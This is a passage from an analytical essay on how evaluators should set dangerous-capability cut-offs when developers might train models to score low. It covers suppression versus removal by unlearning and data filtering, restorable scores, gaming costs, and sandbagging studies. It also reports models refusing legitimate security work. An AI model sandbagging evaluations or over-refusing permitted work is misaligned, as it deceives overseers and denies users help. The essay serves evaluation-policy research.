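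A cut-off of 45 can be the best choice even if few developers can game the evaluation cheaply. If a false pass is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, 45 remains best as long as more than about one model in a hundred comes from a developer who can game at $2 million per point. For harms on the scale of a pandemic, 100 may be far too low a ratio. If the ratio is much higher, the evaluator has to set the cut-off for the developer who can game most cheaply, and all other developers have to meet it too.

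This includes gamers who haven't appeared yet. Suppose a third developer finds a way to lower scores for $1 million per point. Its shift is 30 points, so the cut-off falls to 30. The first developer's safe models now fail from 45 up, and the second developer's fail from 33 up, even though neither company has changed what it does. If the third developer publishes its method and the cost falls to $0.5 million per point, the cut-off returns to 0.

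Lowering the cut-off therefore works only if gaming is hard for everyone who might try it. If one company can do it easily and a false pass would be a catastrophe, the evaluator needs a way to make gaming harder for that company, or a measurement that the training can't change.

### The margins companies already use

AI companies have long set their evaluation cut-offs below the capability level that worries them. Anthropic gave the reason in the first version of its policy, from September 2023. Companies train models in discrete sizes and serious evaluations take a long time, so a model can pass a danger level before anyone has tested it. Anthropic planned to test every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that counts better methods as extra computing power. It aimed for evaluations that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute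 at which a model would become dangerous.

If a model falls just short of the trigger at one test, its effective compute can grow fourfold before the next test and still be only two-thirds that of a dangerous model. The remaining margin lets training continue while the staff finish their evaluations.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) followed the same reasoning with different numbers. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, and to use a buffer to cover the gap between rounds. (In that document, a model "passes" when it does well enough to set off the warning, which is the opposite of how the word is used here.) In 2025, Shah and colleagues described the general practice as a buffer measured in either effective compute or months.

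By May 2025, Anthropic was running its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It measured those improvements by time because it had no better metric. If a model came out just below a danger level, the company could run the next test before effective compute had grown fourfold. Anthropic also left a safety margin in case someone made the model dangerous after stealing it or by using the company's own fine-tuning service. It admitted that these effects were very hard to estimate. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic asks for a strong argument that a model is safe and no longer organises its recommendations around fixed safety levels.

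The headroom for theft comes closest to an allowance for strategic behaviour, but it concerns outsiders who want to raise a model's capability after the test, while the shift G/k concerns a developer who wants to lower the score before it. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed part of the developer problem differently, by counting a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of the original training could bring out the capability. Anthropic reasoned that safety training was probably irrelevant to a model's level, since anyone could undo it for less than that.

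Google's current framework still has a safety buffer, and the company may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress speeds up. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such frameworks, interprets the buffer as an allowance for improvements made after a model's main training. Google would score higher in the review if it explained which improvements it had in mind and what forecasts it used to make sure the buffer was wide enough.

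In Europe the margin is part of a formal commitment. The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* dates from July 2025. Under its Measure 4.1, companies that sign the Code commit to "incorporating a safety margin" when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin has to be appropriate for the risk, and it has to take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three things:

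- the sources of risk, for example if the model's capabilities improve after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if the evaluators failed to bring out the model's full capability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, for example if someone circumvents or disables them.

The measure contains no number or formula, and it doesn't mention a developer's incentive to score low. Under Measure 7.2, companies must report details of their margins to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold.

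METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might put this commitment into its own words. The hypothetical developer applies margins "based on uncertainty levels" and repeats the Code's three sources of uncertainty. The draft mentions deliberate underperformance during evaluation elsewhere, as something a model might do in pursuit of its own goals. For cyberattacks, the draft also offers a measurable danger level, which a model reaches when it solves, half the time, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A company could state its margin in hours on such a scale, but the draft doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

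Anthropic and Google sized their margins by how far a model might advance between tests, and the Code's margin allows for error and change. None of these margins is based on a company's incentive to game the tests. The second item on the Code's list could cover that incentive, because a history of gamed tests would be evidence that similar assessments had been inaccurate. A company would then be estimating its own incentive to cheat in its own report.

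Lowering the cut-off for any reason gives some protection against gaming, but a margin meant for measurement error can be much too small. Suppose the test can understate a model's capability by up to 5 points, so the evaluator lowers the cut-off from 60 to 55. The first developer, who can shift a score by 15 points, can still pass models that originally scored as high as 70. To be safe against both problems, the evaluator has to subtract both amounts and set the cut-off at 40, since a model with a true capability of 60 may score 55 before the developer has done anything. Better tests would shrink the allowance for measurement error, but they wouldn't shrink the allowance for gaming unless they also made the score harder to lower.

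## Training changes the model, not only its score

Under the fourth premise, a model that was dangerous before its developer trained it to pass the test still counts as dangerous afterwards. Hardt and colleagues likewise judge a household as it was before it bought any books. But the training may have made the model safer, and the test score alone doesn't show whether it has.

### The restorable score

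A test score shows what a model does on one occasion, but anyone who steals or downloads the model can train it further. Evaluators therefore also need to know the restorable score, which is the highest score anyone can get from the model by further training within a stated budget, such as $10,000 of computing time and a set of suitable examples. This is the score to compare with the danger level.

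Suppose a developer has a model that scores 70 on a virology test and trains it until it scores 40. The training may have suppressed the capability, removed it, or weakened the model generally. Suppression lowers the test score but leaves the restorable score about the same. Removal lowers both scores, and general weakening lowers both along with the model's scores on harmless subjects.

| | Virology test score | Restorable virology score | Restorable score in ordinary biology |
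|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| After suppression | 40 | 70 | 80 |
| After removal | 40 | 45 | 80 |
| After general weakening | 40 | 45 | 50 |

With the danger level at 60, the suppressed model is still dangerous and the other two trained models are not. All three score 40, so a cut-off of 45 passes them all and a cut-off of 35 fails them all. No cut-off or other rule that uses only the test score can separate them.

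### What this does to the cut-off

The developer in the earlier example gains $30 million by passing and pays $2 million for each point of reduction. We assume for now that suppression and removal cost the same.

If every developer suppresses, the restorable score stays equal to the original score. The fourth premise then holds, and the cut-off of 45 is right.

If every developer removes the capability, and the restorable score falls as far as the test score, the right cut-off is the danger level itself. The developer of a model at 70 spends a little over $20 million to bring it just below 60, and the model that passes really is safe. Models that start at 75 or above cost too much to change, so they fail, as they should. (If removal leaves a gap of five points between the two scores, as in the table above, the cut-off should be 55.)

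| Cut-off | If every developer suppresses | If every developer removes |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | No errors | No errors, but models that start between 60 and 75 stay dangerous |
| 60 | Dangerous models that start between 60 and 75 pass | No errors, and those models become safe |

When developers remove capability, a cut-off of 45 classifies every model correctly but has two drawbacks. First, developers of models between 45 and 60 spend up to $30 million each to remove capability that was never dangerous. Second, more models stay dangerous under the stricter cut-off. The developer of the model at 70, for example, no longer finds removal worthwhile, because removing 25 points would cost $50 million, so it keeps the capability and pays for the safeguards instead.

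An evaluator will probably face some developers who suppress the capability and some who remove it, without knowing which is which. If a false pass is much worse than a false alarm, the evaluator has to keep the cut-off at 45. Developers who made their models safer then face a stricter cut-off than their models need, because other developers may not have done the same.

### Gaming and improvement

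A pupil who studies for an entrance exam becomes a stronger candidate, so the school has no reason to discount that work. Podimata (2025) contrasts two views of such responses in the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*. Hardt and colleagues take the robustness view, treating every response to a rule as gaming and assuming that the right answer about each person stays fixed. Under the improvement view, some features are causal, so changing them changes the right answer, while others are only proxies for it. For example, opening more credit cards may raise a person's credit score without making them more creditworthy.

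In these terms, suppressing a dangerous capability is gaming, while removing it counts as improvement even though it makes the model worse at something. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) draws a similar distinction for ordinary leaderboards, between a model's underlying capability and the effort its developer puts into one benchmark.

An evaluator wants a rule that makes developers choose removal. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when a rule can induce a chosen kind of effort. In its example, a student has limited hours in which to study, cheat on the test or copy homework answers. The teacher sees only the test mark and the homework mark. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework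 mark.

If only the test counts, the student cheats. If both marks count equally, an hour of study is worth 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying only 3, so the student studies. The teacher can therefore get the student to study even though studying is not the quickest way to raise either mark. But if the test counts three times as much as the homework, an hour of cheating is worth 9 points and an hour of study 8, so the student goes back to cheating.

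Kleinberg and Raghavan's general condition depends on what the student could do instead of studying:

1. Take one hour of the effort the evaluator wants.
2. Find the least time the student could spend on any mix of activities to raise every mark by at least as much. Here it would take 2/3 of an hour of cheating and 2/3 of an hour of copying to match an hour of study, or 4/3 hours in all.
3. If that time is less than an hour, no rule that rewards higher marks can induce the effort. The student can always make the swap and use the time left over to raise the marks further.
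4. If the least time is a full hour, so that no swap saves anything, some weighted sum of the marks will induce the effort.

If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the swap would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour, and no choice of weights would get the student to study. The same condition applies to a mix of efforts, such as mostly studying and sometimes practising exam technique. The result also shows that if any rule that rewards higher marks can induce the effort, a weighted sum can too, so more complicated rules have no advantage here.

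### Why one score cannot induce removal

Suppose a capability test gives a single score, and changing that score by one point costs a developer $2 million if it suppresses the capability or $3 million if it removes it. Any developer considering removal could get the same score by suppression for two-thirds of the money, so it would suppress the capability instead.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers rules under which a better mark always earns something extra, so it doesn't apply to a pass/fail cut-off. A simpler argument works there. Two models that both score 40 get the same result, so the developer will reach 40 by whichever method takes less effort. Moving the cut-off changes how far the score has to fall, but it doesn't change which method is easier, as long as each method's effort per point stays constant. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025)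 extends the general analysis to pass/fail rules, and to people who don't fully understand the rule or the effects of their own efforts.

The classroom example suggests adding a second test. Suppose the evaluator requires a pass on both a virology quiz and a laboratory troubleshooting exercise, and a model scores 5 points too high on each. Suppressing each score separately costs the developer $10 million per test, or $20 million in total. Removing the underlying knowledge lowers both scores for $15 million, so removal is now cheaper. If the model had to fall by 10 points on the quiz and 5 on the exercise, the cheapest plan would be to remove enough knowledge to lower both scores by 5 points and suppress the other 5 on the quiz.

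Adding a second test works only if suppression on one test doesn't carry over to the other. In the password experiments, it carried over to new questions. A developer that can suppress a whole subject at once would need only one round of training for both tests. A more promising second measurement is one that changes when a capability is removed but not when it is suppressed, such as the model's score after the evaluator has trained it.

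Repeated testing could also encourage removal. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), Huang, Alkarmi and Liu study people who face a series of increasingly difficult tests. These people keep part of any real improvement for the next test but have to start gaming again each time. If a fraction γ of the improvement survives, and people value the next period's rewards at a fraction β of today's, the long-run cost of a unit of improvement is its immediate cost multiplied by 1 − βγ. If β is 0.9 and γ is 0.5, removal at $3 million per point has a long-run cost of $1.65 million, less than the $2 million for suppression. Some series of tests might therefore induce removal, though Huang and colleagues found that people return to gaming when the bar is too high.

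AI models don't fit this setup very well. Suppression stays in a model's weights, as removal does, so a developer that builds its next version on the old one keeps the benefit of either. The argument works better for a developer that trains each model from scratch and removes knowledge by filtering the training data, because it can reuse the filter.

### The causal question

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) define gaming and improvement more precisely in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Gaming changes the decision about a person without changing the quality the decision rule is meant to measure, while improvement changes both. A rule induces improvement if people's responses to it raise that quality on average across the population.

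Their example is a software company that favors applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. This rule encourages applicants to improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions only make applicants look better. The company could see the same correlation between skill and contributions in either case, so it may not be able to tell from its records of past applicants which kind of rule it has.

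Miller and colleagues proved that nobody can avoid this problem by being clever about rules. Suppose someone had a procedure that, for any population and any costs, finds a rule that induces improvement or reports that there isn't one. To find out whether contributions cause skill or skill causes contributions, give the procedure an artificial problem in which people can freely change their contributions and nothing else, and ask for a rule that raises skill. If it finds one, contributions cause skill. If it reports that there is none, the causation runs the other way. Repeating this for every pair of related variables reveals the direction of every causal link, so the procedure must already contain that knowledge. (The proof assumes that whenever one thing causes another, some change to the first improves the second.)

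Miller and colleagues stress that it is still possible to design good incentives, because people can discover causes, often by experiment. A rule based only on the proxy can also make people improve by luck, if changing the cause and the proxy together is easier than changing the proxy alone. A capability cut-off would work this way if removing the capability happened to be the easiest way to lower a score.

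In AI evaluation, a model's capability affects its score, and lowering the score does not by itself lower the capability. But the evaluator doesn't know whether a particular round of training changed the capability or only how the model answers questions. Observing the model on more tests of the same kind may never settle this, but an experiment that tries to restore the capability can.

### When the rule changes the population

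The cut-off decides which models pass, but the table of cut-offs shows that it also affects how many models are dangerous. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a general theory of such effects in *Performative Prediction*, with strategic classification as a special case. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts, as when a traffic app reports a clear road and drivers fill it. In their framework, each rule produces its own population of cases, and the designer should judge a rule by its errors on the population it creates.

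A designer can then reduce errors by learning, which means predicting the existing population better, or by steering, which means moving the population to where prediction is easier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use these terms in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*. A cut-off of 60 steers the population if developers respond by removing the dangerous capability, because dangerous models that score between 60 and 75 then become safe.

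The theory also distinguishes the best rule overall from one that is merely stable, meaning the data collected under it give no reason to change it. Suppose the evaluator sets the cut-off at 45 and every developer responds by removal. Models that started between 45 and 60 now score just below 45, and those at 60 or above haven't moved. Every cut-off from 45 to 60 would classify these models correctly, so the evaluator has no reason to move the cut-off. A cut-off of 60 would have saved developers money and made some of the dangerous models safe, but the data don't show this.

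Unlike Hardt and colleagues' original game, this framework allows training to change a model's actual capabilities as well as its score. But it takes the population's response to each rule as given, so an evaluator can't use it to predict whether developers will suppress a dangerous capability or remove it.

### Refusals, unlearning and filtered data

A company that trains its model to refuse dangerous questions will lower its score on a virology test if refusals count as wrong answers. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that such training leaves the capability in the underlying model, and people can reach it by fine-tuning or with jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals). Refusal training is therefore suppression, even when the company does it openly and for the sake of safety. It can still be useful if the model stays on the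 company's servers and outsiders can't train it, because what matters then is how much they can get out of it by prompting. The restorable score matters instead once someone steals the model or the company publishes its weights.

Unlearning is a more ambitious approach, in which developers train a finished model to lose particular knowledge. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, distinguishes methods intended to remove knowledge from those intended only to keep it out of the model's answers, and notes that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. Methods intended to remove knowledge may not do so. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that most of the approximate unlearning methods it examined only suppressed information, which remained recoverable from the network's middle layers even when tests of the model's output indicated success.

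The clearest evidence that a test score can't show whether training has removed a capability comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained small models on English and Korean text, with Korean as the unwanted capability, and trained "oracle" models on English alone. They then fine-tuned a bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. They found the same with arithmetic, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

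Lee and colleagues also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the oracle. It behaved the same way too, but relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. So two models can give nearly the same answers to every question but have very different restorable scores, depending on how their developers made them. This counts against defining removal by behaviour alone. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) sets a stricter standard for what it calls true forgetting, which also requires that the model's internal representations contain nothing attributable to the removed data.

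Filtered training data is a harder case for the fourth premise, because there may be no original model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous biology before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. The resulting models had little knowledge of the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted further training on the subject for far longer than models with safeguards added after training.

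These models never had high scores, so nobody lowered them. If the original input is the first finished model, the filtered model is its own original, and under the premise it is correctly classified as safe. If the original is instead the model the developer would have trained without the filter, then under the premise the filtered model is dangerous, which makes little sense. The restorable score avoids this problem because it depends only on the model that exists.

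O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. This required no further training. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with retrieved documents. A restorable score measured without such documents would be too low, so the evaluator should give the model the same documents and tools that an attacker would have, both before and after the further training.

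An average score can also hide what a filter has removed. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein sequence models on data with and without viral proteins. One task was to rank mutations by their effects. On viral proteins, filtering lowered the largest model's agreement with laboratory results by an average of 0.124, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, so the average is a poor guide to the filter's effect on influenza.

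Finally, a developer might pass a virology test by making its model bad at all biology. An evaluator can't distinguish this from removing only virology capability by looking at the virology score and the restorable virology score, so it has to test harmless subjects too. The model does become safer in virology, but people who wanted help with vaccines or schoolwork are worse off, as is the developer that hoped to sell to them.

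Rathi and Radford's results suggest that developers can often keep a dangerous capability out of a model without weakening it generally. Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving the rest of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing individual words and word fragments from the training data damaged biology knowledge less than removing whole documents. Their largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Careful removal can therefore produce the same pattern as suppression, so a low score in one dangerous area and good scores elsewhere don't prove gaming.

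### Is removal only suppression that costs more to undo?

With enough money and data, someone could train any large network, even one that starts from random numbers, to score 70 on a virology test. No removal is therefore permanent, and one could object that suppressing a capability differs from removing it only in how much money and data it takes to restore. The experiments partly support this objection. Lee and colleagues developed a method that adds noise to the weights of a suppressed model and then trains it to recover the behaviour it had before the noise. The more noise they added, the more computing this training took and the harder it became to bring the unwanted capability back. They found a gradual trade-off, with no obvious point at which suppression became removal.

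Maiwald and colleagues' result is more troubling, because even knowledge a model never had can be cheap to add. About $80 of computing time raised the performance of their largest filtered model, which had seen no sequences labelled as viral, to that of an unfiltered model on viral proteins.

The objection is right that removal is a matter of degree, but the definition already allows for this by including a budget. Danger also depends on what an attacker can afford. Testing laboratories similarly rate safes by how long experts with tools need to open them, and a safe is useful even though it can be opened. Suppose further training can raise one model's score from 40 back to 70 for $100, while another model reaches only 45 for $10,000 and needs $1 million to reach 70. If the attacker has $10,000, the first model is dangerous and the second is safe. An attacker with $1 million can make either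 one dangerous, but might do just as well by training some other model, in which case the second model adds little to the threat.

By this standard, filtering did not remove the capability from the protein models for any attacker with $80 and the viral sequences. The evaluator therefore has to state the attacker's budget before claiming that a capability has been removed, as Anthropic did with the 1% limit in its 2023 policy.

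Such a budget includes data and skill as well as money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing, but they note that this assumes the attacker has a suitable dataset, and that some attackers don't know how to fine-tune a language model. If the developer publishes the weights, the budget also has to cover later years, since nobody can recall the copies when training becomes cheaper or someone releases a suitable dataset.

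## What it costs to lower a score by training

Whether a capability is really gone depends on the attacker's budget. The third premise was that the evaluator knows the developer's costs, which determine how far the evaluator has to lower the cut-off. Most of the examples so far use an invented cost of $2 million per point, but experiments on unlearning and data filtering suggest that much of the real cost doesn't depend on the number of points.

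### When each point has a different price

With a single score, the evaluator can still set a suitable cut-off when the cost of lowering the score varies from point to point. Suppose lowering a score by d points costs 0.3d² million dollars, so the first point costs $0.3 million and the tenth $5.7 million. Passing is still worth $30 million, so the developer games the test if 0.3d² is less than 30, or d is less than 10. The shift is 10 points for every model, so with the danger level at 60, the cut-off should be 50.

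The same reasoning works for any cost that starts at zero and rises steadily with distance. The shift is the distance at which the cost reaches the passing gain. A cost based on the square of the distance isn't separable, so Hardt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it, but a more complicated rule still wouldn't help. A developer whose model scores too high will aim for the highest score that passes, because that is the nearest, so no other passing score matters. (This assumes, as before, that raising a score is free.)

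The evaluator only needs to know how many points a score can be lowered before the cost exceeds the passing gain, not the whole cost curve. But the shape of the curve determines how much harm a mistake about the passing gain does.

| Cost of lowering a score by d points, in $ million | Shift if passing is worth $30 million | Shift if passing is worth $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2d | 15 points | 30 points |
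| 0.3d² | 10 points | 14 points |
| 10√d | 9 points | 36 points |

Suppose the evaluator thinks passing is worth $30 million when it is really worth $60 million. Models up to 4 points above the danger level will pass if each point costs more than the last, as in the second row, and models up to 27 points above it will pass if each point costs less than the last, as in the third row.

### One price for any score

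The rule fails when lowering a score has a one-off cost. Suppose a developer must spend $20 million on a training method, and can then give its model any score at no extra cost. If passing is worth $30 million, the developer will pay whether the model starts at 61 or at 95. Moving the cut-off from 60 to 45, or to 10, makes no difference, because the developer can train any model to meet any cut-off that is possible to pass. If the method costs $40 million, no developer will game the test, and the evaluator should put the cut-off at the danger level.

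A small error in estimating this cost can let every dangerous model pass. With a cut-off of 60, none pass if the method costs $31 million, but all do if it costs $29 million. The developer can also spread the cost over several models, so a $40 million method that isn't worth buying for one model is worth buying for two. A company that copies a method someone else has published may pay almost nothing.

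Many real costs will have both an up-front part and a per-point part. If training costs $10 million up front and $2 million per point, the shift is (30 − 10)/2, or 10 points. If each point instead costs $0.1 million, the shift is 200 points, which is more than the whole 100-point scale. Lowering the cut-off therefore works only if a substantial part of the cost grows with every point.

### What the developer pays for

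A developer that trains a model to score lower has to pay for data, computing power and staff. The training may also damage useful skills close to the dangerous one, such as ordinary biology, and the developer may lose customers who wanted the dangerous capability for legitimate work. Expected fines are also a cost if the developer can be caught. Whether these costs grow with each point taken off the score depends on whether the developer suppresses the capability or removes it.

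| Cost | Suppression | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Data and computing power | Mostly one-off | Mostly one-off, but far higher if the model already exists |
| Staff time | Mostly one-off | Mostly one-off |
| Loss of neighbouring skills | Avoidable | Can grow with each point |
| Loss of customers | Avoidable | Can grow with each point |

The sandbagging experiments support the first row of the table in the case of suppression. *AI Sandbagging* showed that researchers could make both frontier and smaller models target a particular score on a capability test. A team that can do this can choose a target score of 30 as easily as one of 50.

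In their study of leaderboards, Chen and colleagues assume that preparing for a benchmark becomes progressively more expensive, because useful data are cheap to collect only at first. That is plausible when the aim is to raise a score and the model has to learn to answer questions it gets wrong. To lower a score, the developer only has to make the model miss questions it gets right, and there is no obvious reason why the fortieth of these should cost more than the first.

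### Suppression is cheap and easy to undo

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, half of the bilingual model's two billion tokens (words and word fragments) of training text were Korean. Standard unlearning methods suppressed its Korean almost perfectly, using labelled examples that amounted to less than 0.01% of that text. The model was small, however, with only 100 million parameters.

Restoring a suppressed capability also takes little compute. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested three unlearning methods, including its own, K-FADE, on a model with seven billion parameters. Another 200 training steps, with eight examples per step, restored nearly all of the model's performance on the biology part of WMDP. K-FADE held up best when the further training used Wikipedia text, but it did not withstand training on documents related to the forgotten subject. A developer that keeps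 control of the weights can reapply the K-FADE update after each round of fine-tuning with little extra compute, so nearly all the compute for suppression is needed only once.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for this fragility. A network represents each piece of text internally as a list of numbers, and these lists vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the strong directions, and retraining easily reverses those changes. When a method changed the weak directions instead, retraining restored much less of the knowledge tested by the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP.

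Better unlearning doesn't always last longer, though. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that did very well on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about invented authors. In one test, BLADE scored 0.970 and the next-best method scored 0.828, on a measure that combines what the model forgot with what it retained and where 1 is perfect. Both methods did worse when the researchers trained the model on the forgotten facts again.

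Studies of deliberate underperformance found similar results. In Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations*, safety training raised a model from 36.1% to 95.6% of its normal performance on a dangerous-capability test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) restored the performance of every underperforming model with a single correct demonstration.

None of this fragility troubles a developer whose only aim is to pass, because an evaluator that only measures will never retrain the model.

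These were small models, and the same work on a frontier model would cost far more. Reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100. Even at ten thousand times $100, a short training run would cost only $1 million, against a gain from passing of $30 million in the example. Unless staff time or some other cost is very large, suppression probably costs less than the gain from passing, so in the one-off case every model can pass.

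### The price of lasting removal

Filtering the training data is the best-tested way to make a low score last. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the classifier in their filter used 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips. Their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had failed within several hundred steps.

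This resistance is large only by comparison. The attacks took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they are harmless stand-ins for the more dangerous material an attacker would need.

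When Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens out of the training data, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

They also compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method. Retraining the unlearned model to normal performance took one-thirteenth as many tokens as retraining the token-filtered one, and the gap was wider for larger models. Before any retraining, though, the unlearned model was substantially worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. An evaluator who tested the models only at that stage would have judged the unlearned model the safest, even though its lost ability was the easiest to restore.

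O'Brien and colleagues found something similar with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a harmful subject. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, circuit breaking lowered the score slightly more than filtering did. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia text without any biology quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

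Filtering takes little extra compute if the developer decides on it before training, but a developer with an existing model has to train it again. In small models, Lee and colleagues' method of adding noise and retraining matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the compute of a new training run.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million. At O'Brien and colleagues' ratio, filtering from the start would add less than $1 million, while removing the capability afterwards would cost $60 million to $80 million. If passing were worth $30 million, a developer might well filter in advance but would not remove the capability from a finished model that had failed. To encourage filtering, the evaluator therefore has to announce the cut-off before the developer trains the model, and the developer has to guess how the model would have scored without the filter.

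The costs of removing a capability are also mostly one-off, but here low costs are desirable. If every developer chose removal, and it cost less than the gain from passing however far a model started above the cut-off, a cut-off at the danger level would lead developers to make every dangerous model safe. Low removal costs do not help if suppression costs even less.

A very low cut-off can make it impossible to pass by removing knowledge. On WMDP's biology questions, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so a model that knows no virology may still score far above the 25% expected from guessing. If the cut-off were 40%, a developer might remove all the relevant knowledge and still fail, while one that suppressed the capability could lower the score as far as it liked. O'Brien and colleagues addressed this by dropping every question that three other models could answer from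 the options alone, which left 868.

### Losing useful skills and customers

If developers give up more with each point they take off a score, the loss is most likely in the model's useful skills. Rathi and Radford varied their filter to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and measured how much ability in biology a model lost for a given loss in medicine. Their largest token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology, the subject closest to medicine. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much data could also affect a model in ways standard tests don't detect.

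The damage done by lowering a score can depend more on the developer's skill than on how far the score drops. When Lee and colleagues tried to remove multiplication and division from a model, one unlearning method left it with 6.8% accuracy on those problems and 62% on addition and subtraction. Another method left it with 1.3% and 80%. The second method lowered the unwanted score further and did less damage to the useful one, so an evaluator couldn't work out the damage from the size of the drop.

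Lee and colleagues also tested a less compute-intensive version of their method on a public model with two billion parameters. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. They think the cause was too little retraining, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data. If so, a developer can choose between using more computing power and losing more of the model's skills, and the evaluator would need to know which it chose.

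The kind of capability matters too. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise scientific knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its training documents. Hacking skill seems harder to separate from general capability. Anthropic deliberately avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *24th July 2026*, the company reports that the model still improved substantially at them as it became more capable in general. It came close to Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model, at finding security flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic similarly attributes the cyber skill of a smaller model, Sonnet 5, to general capability.

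In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that avoiding cyber training will not work for long. To hold a cyber score down, a developer would then have to train against it while improving the model's coding, and the model would probably lose more coding ability with each further point removed. The cost of actually removing cyber capability may therefore rise with distance, as the formula requires.

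Some customers would want the capability that the training removes. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model for security work after a model from an unnamed American company refused its requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that analysing an attack looks much like preparing one, so safeguards block a lot of legitimate work.

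A developer can avoid part of this loss by exempting trusted customers. Anthropic, for example, lets security professionals apply to have some of its cyber safeguards lifted. It could not offer them a capability it had removed from the model. The prospect of losing customers therefore discourages removal much more than suppression.

### What developers have been shown to do

Nearly all documented cases of developers tuning models for a test involve raising scores. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who in 2024 described "training on the test task", in which a developer prepares a model for the kind of question a benchmark contains without using the test questions. This can raise scores without a comparable gain in general ability. Benchmark rules often don't forbid it, and it is hard to detect. Chen and colleagues also cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh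 and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that such tuning can make leaderboards misleading.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the best-known case. In April 2025, Meta submitted a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public leaderboard based on head-to-head comparisons. The model briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different version of Llama-4 Maverick to the public. LMArena said it had expected Meta to interpret the leaderboard's policy differently. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised its rules.

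Ferrara compares this with Volkswagen, which wanted a low reading. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected a laboratory emissions test and changed the engine's settings, so that its cars polluted far less in the test than on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. The case shows that a large company will sometimes game a safety test when a low result is valuable. A manufacturer can also spread the cost of software over every car it sells.

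There is no publicly documented case of an AI developer secretly training a model to score low on a dangerous-capability test. The examples of deliberate underperformance that Ferrara collects come from experiments in which researchers created or provoked the behaviour to study it.

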